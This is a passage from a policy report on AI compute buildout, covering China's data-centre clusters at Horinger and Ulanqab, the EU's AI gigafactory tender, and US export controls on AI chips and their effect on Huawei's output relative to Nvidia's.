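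On 31 July the NDRC forecast 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The NDRC expects most of the money to come from companies, so this is probably not the June plan at twice the size. The forecast averages about $118 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest about six times as much in 2026, though not all of it in AI.

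Parts of the June plan have nevertheless reached official policy in a weaker form. In its five-year plan of 7 September, the industry ministry promises more work to make data centres compatible with domestic chips, but the state broadcaster's report, 央视新闻's *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026), gives no percentage. Guangdong's plan of 26 November "encourages" computing centres to use domestic chips first, according to 证券时报's *利好来了，事关万亿赛道* (2026). On the same day, with the State Council's consent, three central agencies published a plan for a new communications network, which includes faster links between computing hubs and a single national platform to schedule computing. Beijing could still impose a quota through unpublished instructions, which would be easier to enforce on China Mobile than on a private company such as Alibaba.

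### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Horinger, near Inner Mongolia's capital Hohhot, has one of the best-documented AI data centres running on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Huawei owns the chips, and Epoch AI believes they are the company's own Ascend 910B and 910C models. Work began in October 2023, and the site has grown one building at a time.

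| Building | Start of operation | Site's compute afterwards | Site's IT power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 19,000 H100e | 42 MW |
| 4 | May 2026 | 41,000 H100e | 87 MW |
| 5 | August 2026 | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW |
| 2 | Late December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 H100e | 216 MW |
| 6 | February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 H100e | 351 MW |

Huawei does not publish these figures, so Epoch AI estimates them from satellite images, company statements and what it knows about the chips. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment around a building roughly indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI leaves out a third group of buildings at Horinger because it has too little cooling for AI work. For the rest, it considers which chips Huawei could have installed at the time and how much computing they do per watt. It then reduces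 the capacity to allow for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the surrounding development zone.

The images also help to date each opening. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the picture. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the building. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Building 2 showed no such signs of operation in August. Epoch AI dated its opening to December by taking a local government notice of completion in September and adding three months for installing the servers.

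Building 6 reportedly has space for 100,000 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950 chips. At 76 per cent occupancy it would hold 76,000, and Epoch AI expects it to add 37,000 H100-equivalents. Each Ascend 950 therefore counts as about half an H100.

These estimates have weaknesses. A turning fan shows that a building is producing heat but is weak evidence of how many of its racks are full, and an occupancy rate for the whole zone may be wrong for a single building. The cost estimate is the least direct. Epoch AI's current and projected figures for Horinger both work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as its general average, so it appears to have calculated the $6.4 billion from the site's power. Huawei may have spent a quite different amount because it makes its own chips.

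Even with a large error in the estimate, Horinger would be far smaller than the leading American sites. It has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. That implies Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e. Horinger also needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100e, compared with 0.8 kilowatts at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Chip supply limits how quickly China can close the gap, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

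### Ulanqab and the speed of construction

A campus at Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometres north-west of Beijing, is larger than Horinger, which is also in Inner Mongolia. It has an estimated 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). That is about a tenth of Colossus 2. The data-centre company VNET built the campus, possibly for ByteDance.

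VNET began clearing the land in March 2024. The first building opened about 15 months later, in July 2025, and three more followed by December. At Horinger, Huawei took 20 months to open its first building and almost three years to open three. VNET's first buildings took about a year each from clearing to operation, but Epoch AI expects those in the western part of the campus to take about two years.

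Work at Abilene began at about the same time. In April 2026 the site had about 0.6 gigawatts of facility power running, while the VNET campus was at 221 megawatts of IT power. Allowing for the difference between the two measures, the American site had added roughly twice as much capacity. These are only two sites, but they do not support the idea that a Chinese developer can always build an AI campus faster.

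The city as a whole is stronger evidence of Chinese speed, because so many projects are being built at once. By the end of 2025 Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-centre projects with total investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Electricity use is better evidence than announced investment, and in the first half of 2026 the city's data centres used 4 billion kilowatt-hours, 85 per cent more than a year earlier. That is an average of about 0.9 gigawatts, close to the full capacity of Abilene, though some of it powers ordinary cloud computing rather than AI.

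### How much cheap power is worth

People who think China has the advantage mainly cite its electricity supply. BloombergNEF expects power demand from Chinese data centres to rise by 151 per cent to 329 terawatt-hours by 2030, still only 2.4 per cent of the country's electricity. The State Council approved four nuclear power projects on one day in July 2026, while American developers were turning to their own gas plants. Chinese local officials also welcome the kind of project that American towns increasingly oppose.

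Plentiful electricity also helps China use less efficient chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger uses about 2.6 times as much power as Abilene for the same amount of compute. A developer in Inner Mongolia may be able to make up the difference by asking for more power, which an American developer with a fixed grid connection could not do.

But cheap electricity lowers the cost of AI much less. At full load, Horinger's computing equipment would use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about 520 million yuan, or $75 million, a little over 1 per cent of the site's estimated capital cost. Halving the price of power would save Huawei far less than a modest cut in the cost of its chips. A site's access to enough power matters more than the price.

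In some parts of China, the grid connection takes longer to build than the data centre, The Star reports. The Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, which BloombergNEF rates as the most competitive location today, has expensive electricity and quotas on energy use. In June 2026 the NDRC's spokesperson acknowledged that obstacles in planning and pricing make it harder to coordinate computing with the new grid. China's power advantage therefore varies by region and is greatest in places far from most customers.

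### Empty racks and scarce chips

Many data centres in the west have struggled to find those customers. In 2025 a telecommunications association in Beijing found that clients were using only 34 to 41 per cent of the racks in three of the ten national clusters, at Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, as Hanso reports. Many sites stored data instead of processing it, and analysts joked about "Eastern Data, Western Storage". The causes included:

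- **Incentives.** Some local governments built for the subsidies without a clear plan for who would use the buildings. Struggling property investors also put money into data centres.
- **Network costs.** A private line with a capacity of one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, which could be three-quarters of the total cost of a job. Some data took a long detour, first west from Qingyang to Lanzhou and only then back towards the coast.
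- **Incompatible systems.** Data centres used different chips and operating systems, so a job prepared for one site could fail at another.

By March 2026 Chinese users and businesses were processing 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) a day, more than 1,000 times as many as two years before. An executive at Sugon, which runs part of the national supercomputing network, told Xinhua that shared scheduling had raised use of that network from under 50 per cent to full load. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but the growth in Ulanqab's electricity use also suggests that new sites are being used. In Guizhou, more than 90 per cent of computing customers come from outside the province.

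Even with high use, the investment may not pay off. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. BloombergNEF still sees a risk that enthusiasm for the policy will lead to the kind of overcapacity already seen in other Chinese industries. The central government seems to share the concern, since it now requires national approval for large projects. Zhongwei also now rewards developers only after they have found customers and installed equipment.

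China can have idle data centres and a chip shortage at the same time. A half-empty data centre in Gansu may have plenty of space and power but lack the chips or the network connection that an AI company needs. The low occupancy figures also measure racks, and an occupied rack may hold old servers or idle chips. Counting data centres, or adding up the investment local governments announce, therefore exaggerates how much useful AI computing China has. The national total in EFLOPS is more reliable. In May 2026, according to China Daily, officials credited the Horinger cluster, which includes Ulanqab, with 273 EFLOPS of AI computing, equal to about 276,000 H100s. The two sites described above accounted for about 164,000 of these at the time, and the cluster has many other data centres, so the official figure is plausible.

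### What Beijing says it wants

Beijing justifies the network mainly on domestic economic grounds. The State Council discussed the "six networks" programme, which includes computing, water and the grid, as a way to increase demand at home. The NDRC cites private investment and stable growth. Eastern Data, Western Compute is also meant to develop poorer regions, although how much the host provinces gain is disputed.

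Self-reliance comes up almost as often. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, touring data centres in May 2026, called for domestic hardware and software to go from "merely 'usable' to truly 'easy to use'". Ma's *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks* (2026) reports that the November communications plan aims for greater control over supply chains and wider use of Chinese high-end chips. Some of this is a reaction to US policy. Xi Jinping held a meeting on AI with the party leadership in 2025 that concentrated on sovereignty in hardware and software, and Hanso thinks it was probably a direct response to American restrictions. If so, treating AI as a race has helped produce some of the behaviour that supporters of that view cite as evidence for it.

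The November plan also sets a successor to the leadership goal of 2017, calling for China's basic communications networks to stay ahead. On the same day, eight ministries published a plan for trade in services that encourages AI companies to combine hardware, computing and software into complete packages for foreign customers. This approach closely resembles the American export programme. Xinhua also promotes the sale of AI services abroad and reports that Chinese models led usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, for 15 weeks up to early August.

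The American description of a race therefore fits a contest for markets and supply chains better than a sprint to AGI. The industry ministry wants clusters of 100,000 chips or more, which would be useful for training frontier models, and a government with secret ambitions would not announce them. But the public target for the whole country is a fairly modest 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing in 2030, or about 10 million H100e if the target uses the same 16-bit measure as the current statistics. That is only twice what Epoch AI projects for OpenAI's New Mexico campus alone at the end of 2028. Reaching the target would require Chinese capacity to grow by about 37 per cent a year, a quarter of the latest annual rate. Beijing either does not think it needs to match American compute or doubts that it can get enough chips to try.

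## The European Union: the AI gigafactories

The European Union is trying to attract large AI data centres, which it calls "AI gigafactories", by promising to be one of their first customers. It has no cloud company on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft, and no single government that can direct state-owned telecom operators as China's can. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the gigafactories in February 2025 and opened bidding for up to seven on 30 July 2026. Construction of the first should begin in 2027.

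### From InvestAI to seven sites

The EU already has 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that give researchers and small companies access to AI computing and free advice. They represent an investment of €2.6 billion in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). EuroHPC JU, the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, is the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers and manages the gigafactory tender. Its JUPITER supercomputer in Germany is among the world's ten most powerful, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). JUPITER has about 24,000 H100e, roughly a fortieth of the compute at OpenAI's site in Abilene.

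Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The plan was to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. The Commission counts private investment it hopes to attract as mobilised money, so the €200 billion was not a public budget.

Companies expressed a lot of interest. An informal call in 2025 drew 76 proposals worth more than €230 billion. The European Commission now counts 77, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. The companies expected to buy at least three million of the latest GPUs in total, the Commission reported, which is about half as many chips as Nvidia is likely to sell in 2026. But the proposals did not commit anyone to invest, and any company that might want to bid later had good reason to submit one.

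In January 2026 the Council, which represents the member governments, gave EuroHPC JU the legal power to support gigafactories. By July the plan had grown to seven sites and €30 billion, which is what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest in about 17 days. Up to €10 billion would come from EU and national budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors.

### What the public money buys

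Public authorities will not pay for construction. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a winning group of companies raises the money, builds the data centre and has up to 18 months from signing the contract to open it. Once the site passes a technical audit, the EU and the member states pay for computing time for five years, at a price agreed in advance. If more money becomes available from the next EU budget, they sign further contracts, and the operator has 12 months to expand the site to its full size.

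The EU's purchases may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the site's computing equipment. Member states must at least match them, so the two together can cover about a third. The law also allowed direct contributions to the cost of the equipment, but EuroHPC JU chose to buy computing time, as the European think tank Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). This leaves the construction risk with the companies, but the guaranteed income should make it easier for them to borrow.

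| | Lot 1: four medium-sized sites | Lot 2: three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute at opening (phase 1) | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum compute at full size (phase 2) | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU purchases per site, phase 1 | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU purchases per site, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
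| Possible host countries | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Only the funding for phase 1 is firm. The EU is contributing €1 billion and the member states at least €1 billion, together a fifth of the €10 billion headline figure. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which was still under negotiation when the call opened. Bidders therefore have to plan a full-sized site without knowing whether the EU and member states will buy anything from the second half of the site.

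The purchases are also less focused on training frontier models than the programme's publicity suggests. At the medium-sized sites, half of the computing time that the authorities first buy will go to platforms on which developers build and adjust their own models, and half to ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small companies. At the large sites the split is 60 to 40. A European laboratory could get a large block of computing capacity for a single training run only if the authorities requested it, and only on a "best-efforts basis", because the operator also has commercial customers.

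### Who may bid, and by when

Bidders can be consortia or companies set up for the purpose. Each must name a coordinator controlled by EU entities or citizens, and a host company established in the EU must operate the site. Other members may come from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so American companies can take part. In June 2026 EuroHPC JU told prospective bidders that they would also need average annual turnover of more than €200 million and recent experience building and running an AI data centre of at least 5 MW, requirements that few start-ups could meet alone.

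Nokia, the telecom operator Telia and three younger companies, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, announced one such consortium in November. They want to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as a single gigafactory, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Finland belongs to Lot 1, so the group presumably has until February to bid. In Germany, the contenders include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's owner, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. Spain's candidates include Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the Catalan government. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described their bid as far from ready for the EU's deadline.

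Both lots originally closed on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies usually submit complicated bids late. On 5 November EuroHPC JU separated the two lots. The large sites kept the 3 December deadline, while the medium-sized sites moved to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

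The reason is plausible. EuroHPC JU's guidance requires governments to make firm funding commitments six weeks before bids close, so those in Lot 1 now have until about Christmas. EuroHPC JU does not appear to have published the number of bids for the large sites by 5 December.

EuroHPC JU originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). With 18 months for construction, the first sites would open around mid-2028, which is also the date in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The medium-sized sites are now 12 weeks behind that plan and will probably open in autumn 2028 at the earliest. Reaching full size will likely take until 2029 or later.

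### How much compute seven gigafactories would hold

News reports, such as ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), commonly put each gigafactory at 100,000 or more advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 with a combined performance of 23 million H100e, or about 3.9 H100e per chip. Seven sites with 100,000 of these chips each would hold about 2.7 million H100e, or about 12 per cent of Nvidia's estimated output for the year.

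The calculation assumes that all seven sites go ahead at the same size and use only Nvidia chips of average 2026 performance, and that the 100,000 figure refers to physical chips. But the tender measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). A consortium could reach 100,000 H100e with about 26,000 of Nvidia's 2026 chips, and four of the seven sites need only 75,000 H100e. The programme's minimum size is therefore less than a quarter of what the headlines imply.

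| Assumption about the seven sites | Compute | Nvidia chips needed | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 physical chips each | 2.7 million H100e | 700,000 | 12% |
| Minimum power, with equipment as efficient as Abilene's | 1.15 million H100e | 295,000 | 5% |
| Minimum compute at full size | 600,000 H100e | 154,000 | 2.6% |
| Minimum compute at opening | 220,000 H100e | 56,000 | 1% |

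A large gigafactory of the minimum size would hold less compute than the average building at Abilene. All seven sites together would open with only slightly more compute than Huawei and VNET already have at Horinger and Ulanqab. These comparisons are approximate because EuroHPC JU scores chips on its own performance index, which may differ from Epoch AI's.

The winners will probably build more than the minimum. EuroHPC JU gives extra points for more chips, and it limits its purchases to 17 per cent of the equipment cost, so larger sites can receive more EU money. By Epoch AI's cost figures, the equipment for 40,000 H100e would cost about €740 million, which would limit the EU's share to about €125 million. A large site would need to open with some 64,000 H100e to qualify for the full €200 million.

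The power requirement also suggests larger sites. At Abilene's efficiency, 100,000 H100e need about 80 MW, but EuroHPC JU asks for 150 MW unless a bidder can justify less. The informal proposals of 2025 averaged at least 39,000 GPUs each, or about 150,000 H100e with 2026 chips. Seven sites of that size would have roughly 1.1 million H100e, close to the estimate from the power requirement. This is a reasonable central guess for the whole programme, and is about as much compute as Abilene has now.

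### The cost of a year's delay

Opening the sites quickly may matter more to investors than the public purchases do. *The Compute Coalition* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a paper by three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, models the finances of data centres in different countries. The model includes construction, equipment and running costs, taxes, revenue and the time a project takes to open. In the model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 per cent of its total value.

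Other disadvantages, including a doubling of the electricity price, cost less than a year's delay. Losing typical state tax incentives costs about 60 per cent as much, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much. Chips and other computing equipment account for most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change a company's choice of country.

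The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead the model's ranking, mainly because large projects open fastest there. Germany comes last because its projects take longest. But Finland ranks just behind the leaders and would overtake the United States if American projects took a year longer. Europe's problem is therefore partly specific to Germany, or at least some member states have already avoided it.

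For the EU, the model suggests that guaranteed purchases cannot make up for slow permits and grid connections. If the American figure applied in Europe and rose in proportion to a site's size, a year's delay would cost a 150 MW gigafactory about $750 million. Public purchases from that site could reach €2 billion (about $2.3 billion), but the operator would have to supply computing in return. It would therefore gain only the profit on those sales and the cheaper loans available with a guaranteed customer. A delay of a year or two could easily cancel that gain.

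The EU took almost 18 months to go from launching InvestAI to calling for tenders, longer than VNET took to clear its land at Ulanqab and open a first building. The funding rules then caused another delay, because every site needs matching money from a national budget. The 18-month limit on construction should help, since it favours bidders that already have land, permits and a power connection. But most of those depend on national and local authorities, and EuroHPC JU cannot grant them.

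A Commission report of June 2026, cited by ABC News, found that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. This is a smaller handicap than it appears, because on the Carnegie figures a company should accept double the American price to open a year sooner. At triple the price, the extra cost might outweigh the time saved.

There are two reasons not to apply the model too strictly. First, it measures returns to investors, and a government that wants sovereign compute may reasonably accept a lower return, as it would for a reserve power station. Second, its central case is an American data centre, where customers are plentiful. European operators are less sure of finding customers, so a public promise to buy could itself save time if banks would otherwise refuse to lend.

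### Independence from two powers

European leaders usually justify the gigafactories as a way to depend less on others. "A European AI is essential for our future independence," von der Leyen said in September 2025, in a speech that Open Future quotes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the sites "key to our technological sovereignty," according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

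The concern is dependence on both the United States and China. ABC News reports that European leaders fear foreign technology could be "weaponized" against Europe, as Trump attacks the EU's technology rules and China limits supplies of critical minerals. In computing, though, the worry is mostly about the United States. The five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American, and the Commission warned in a June report that relying on them exposes European data to foreign access and puts services at risk of interruption.

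Unlike the American goal, sovereignty does not require overtaking anyone, so a new campus in Texas does not by itself make Europe less sovereign. If sovereignty means running hospitals, ministries and factories on European computers, a million H100e might meet much of the need, especially as older levels of AI performance become cheaper. If it means training frontier models in Europe, the compute required rises whenever the leaders build more. The Commission wants both, and its talk of competitiveness and of becoming an "AI continent" also partly frames AI as a race.

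### American chips and American customers

Critics object that a data centre full of American chips cannot make Europe independent of the United States. Stan (2026) raised this objection in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, published the day the call opened. Europe has no rival to Nvidia, and EuroHPC JU insists on the latest processors, so every site will probably use American chips.

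A data centre's location determines which country's police and courts have jurisdiction over the building, but its operator decides who can read the logs, cut off a customer or hand over data. The operator may also have to obey a foreign government, since the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to provide data stored abroad.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues examined how common foreign operators are. They used an AI tool to search 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and collected 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects by number and 48 per cent by value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent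 of all the projects by value.

These shares are rough. The operator is unknown for 36 per cent of the investment, so the true American share could be higher. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about three-quarters of the value. But the researchers used a standard search question about partnerships with large companies, which may have turned up more American projects than a neutral search would have. The data end in 2024, cover the whole world and use investment as a stand-in for compute. Even a much smaller American share would support the main finding that building a data centre at home does not by itself put it under domestic control.

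The gigafactory rules deal with much of this problem. An EU-controlled coordinator must lead each project, qualified staff inside the EU must run the critical systems, and the site's operating data must stay under the law of a member state. A typical American-run cloud region in Frankfurt or Dublin would not meet those conditions.

However, gigafactories may sign up American hyperscalers as "anchor customers", large early buyers that make the business viable, and the services these customers sell on need not follow the sovereignty rules. The operator must still screen all end users. Open Future argues that the companies with enough demand to fill the sites will probably be the ones whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. Bidders have to show how they will add European customers over time, but EuroHPC JU sets no maximum share for the hyperscalers. A gigafactory could therefore meet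 every rule and still serve mainly as extra capacity for Microsoft or Google in its first years.

Control over the supply of chips is the hardest to obtain. Installed chips would keep working if relations with the United States broke down, so a gigafactory would give Europe more security than capacity rented there. But expanding the gigafactory or replacing its old chips would still require American companies to sell new ones and the US government to allow the sales. The second phase, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the minimum compute, is therefore more exposed to a breakdown in relations than the first. EuroHPC JU expects each site to run European-controlled software within four years of opening, but it only encourages the use of European-designed chips and lets bidders judge when those are good enough.

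## US chip export controls and China's supply of chips

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used with them, and the machines that make both. It has tightened the rules repeatedly since the first country-wide limits of October 2022, but has twice let Nvidia sell China chips it had previously blocked. Chinese companies get their compute from domestic chips, licensed imports, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad, and US rules now affect all four. Supporters of the controls regard Nvidia's large lead over Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, as the policy's main achievement. Critics say the controls are pushing China to build an industry that will not need American suppliers.

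### What the controls cover

The three kinds of restriction work together. Chinese factories cannot make chips as dense as those of Taiwan's TSMC without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Without foreign HBM, Huawei cannot equip all the processors those factories do make. The limits on finished chips block the obvious alternative of buying from Nvidia.

Many of these goods come from outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, controls them by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology. It extended that authority in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) began the same month.

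BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP is about 15,800.

### The H20 and the H200

BIS issued the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022, extended them to Macau in January 2023 and tightened them in October 2023. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

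In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 chip to China by requiring a licence. Three months later it reversed the decision, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.

In January 2026 the administration made it possible to export a much stronger chip, the H200, to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to export them. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that China will receive no more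 than half as many of the chips as US customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The US government also collected a 25 per cent tariff on the sales by routing the chips through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Few H200s reached China at first. In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), even though Washington had by then licensed a wider group of buyers. Beijing allowed the first deliveries in August under its own case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of each company's allowance, thought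 to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. That condition conflicted with US policy, because BIS still presumed that it would refuse H200s for Chinese companies' sites in third countries.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Those sales would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 H200s at $25,000 to $30,000 each, about as much compute as Huawei has at Horinger. Beijing had been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia.

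### The rules in December 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent American chips abroad more easily than it could own them. BIS confirmed in guidance that sending an advanced chip anywhere outside the United States requires a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in China, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and legally rent them to a Chinese AI company.

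The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips going into any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or roughly three racks of Nvidia's 2026 chips. BIS counts linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among them. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the official American term for AI, describes the aim as preventing customers from getting around the limits on physical shipments.

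Overseas data centres can still rent AI chips to Chinese customers without a licence for recommendation systems in online shops and social media, or for small amounts of compute below the rule's threshold, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

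| Way for a Chinese company to get compute | US rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy Blackwell or better chips | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| Buy H200s or weaker advanced chips for use in China | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| Rent advanced chips abroad | Supplier needs a licence above 12 million TPP, with some exemptions |
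| Buy through a middleman in Southeast Asia | Illegal without a licence |

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to make smuggling harder. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. The rule repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration had declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule since May 2025.

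Congress may impose stricter controls. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the package targets makers of chipmaking equipment such as the Dutch company ASML. The administration changed its mind about the H20 within three months, but a ban in law would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule.

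### How fewer and weaker chips add up to a 25-fold gap

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei and Nvidia would each make that year, and converted the figures into H100-equivalents to compare them.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average compute per chip | 0.59 H100e | 3.9 H100e | 6.6 times |
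| Total compute | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 times |

The last row follows from the first two. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as powerful. Epoch AI rounds the combined ratio to 25. At this rate Nvidia produces Huawei's annual output in two weeks. The estimates are uncertain, but even at the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, its total is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

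Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's mainly because of how they are made. Huawei's main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC lacks the best lithography machines, so it must print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. Each defect ruins a larger share of the output when the pieces of silicon are larger, which is probably why Huawei made the two processors in its new Ascend 950 about 40 per cent smaller than those in the previous model, the 910C. The Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100 and is roughly four years behind Nvidia's chips.

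The performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often limits inference, so Huawei's chips are more competitive at running a finished model than at training one.

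Software widens the gap further, because Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's. H100e figures don't reflect this difference, since they are based on chips' rated speeds. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Memory as the bottleneck

A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read much of the model from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast enough for this, but Chinese companies are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's chip production by adding up the memory available to the company from each source.

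| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

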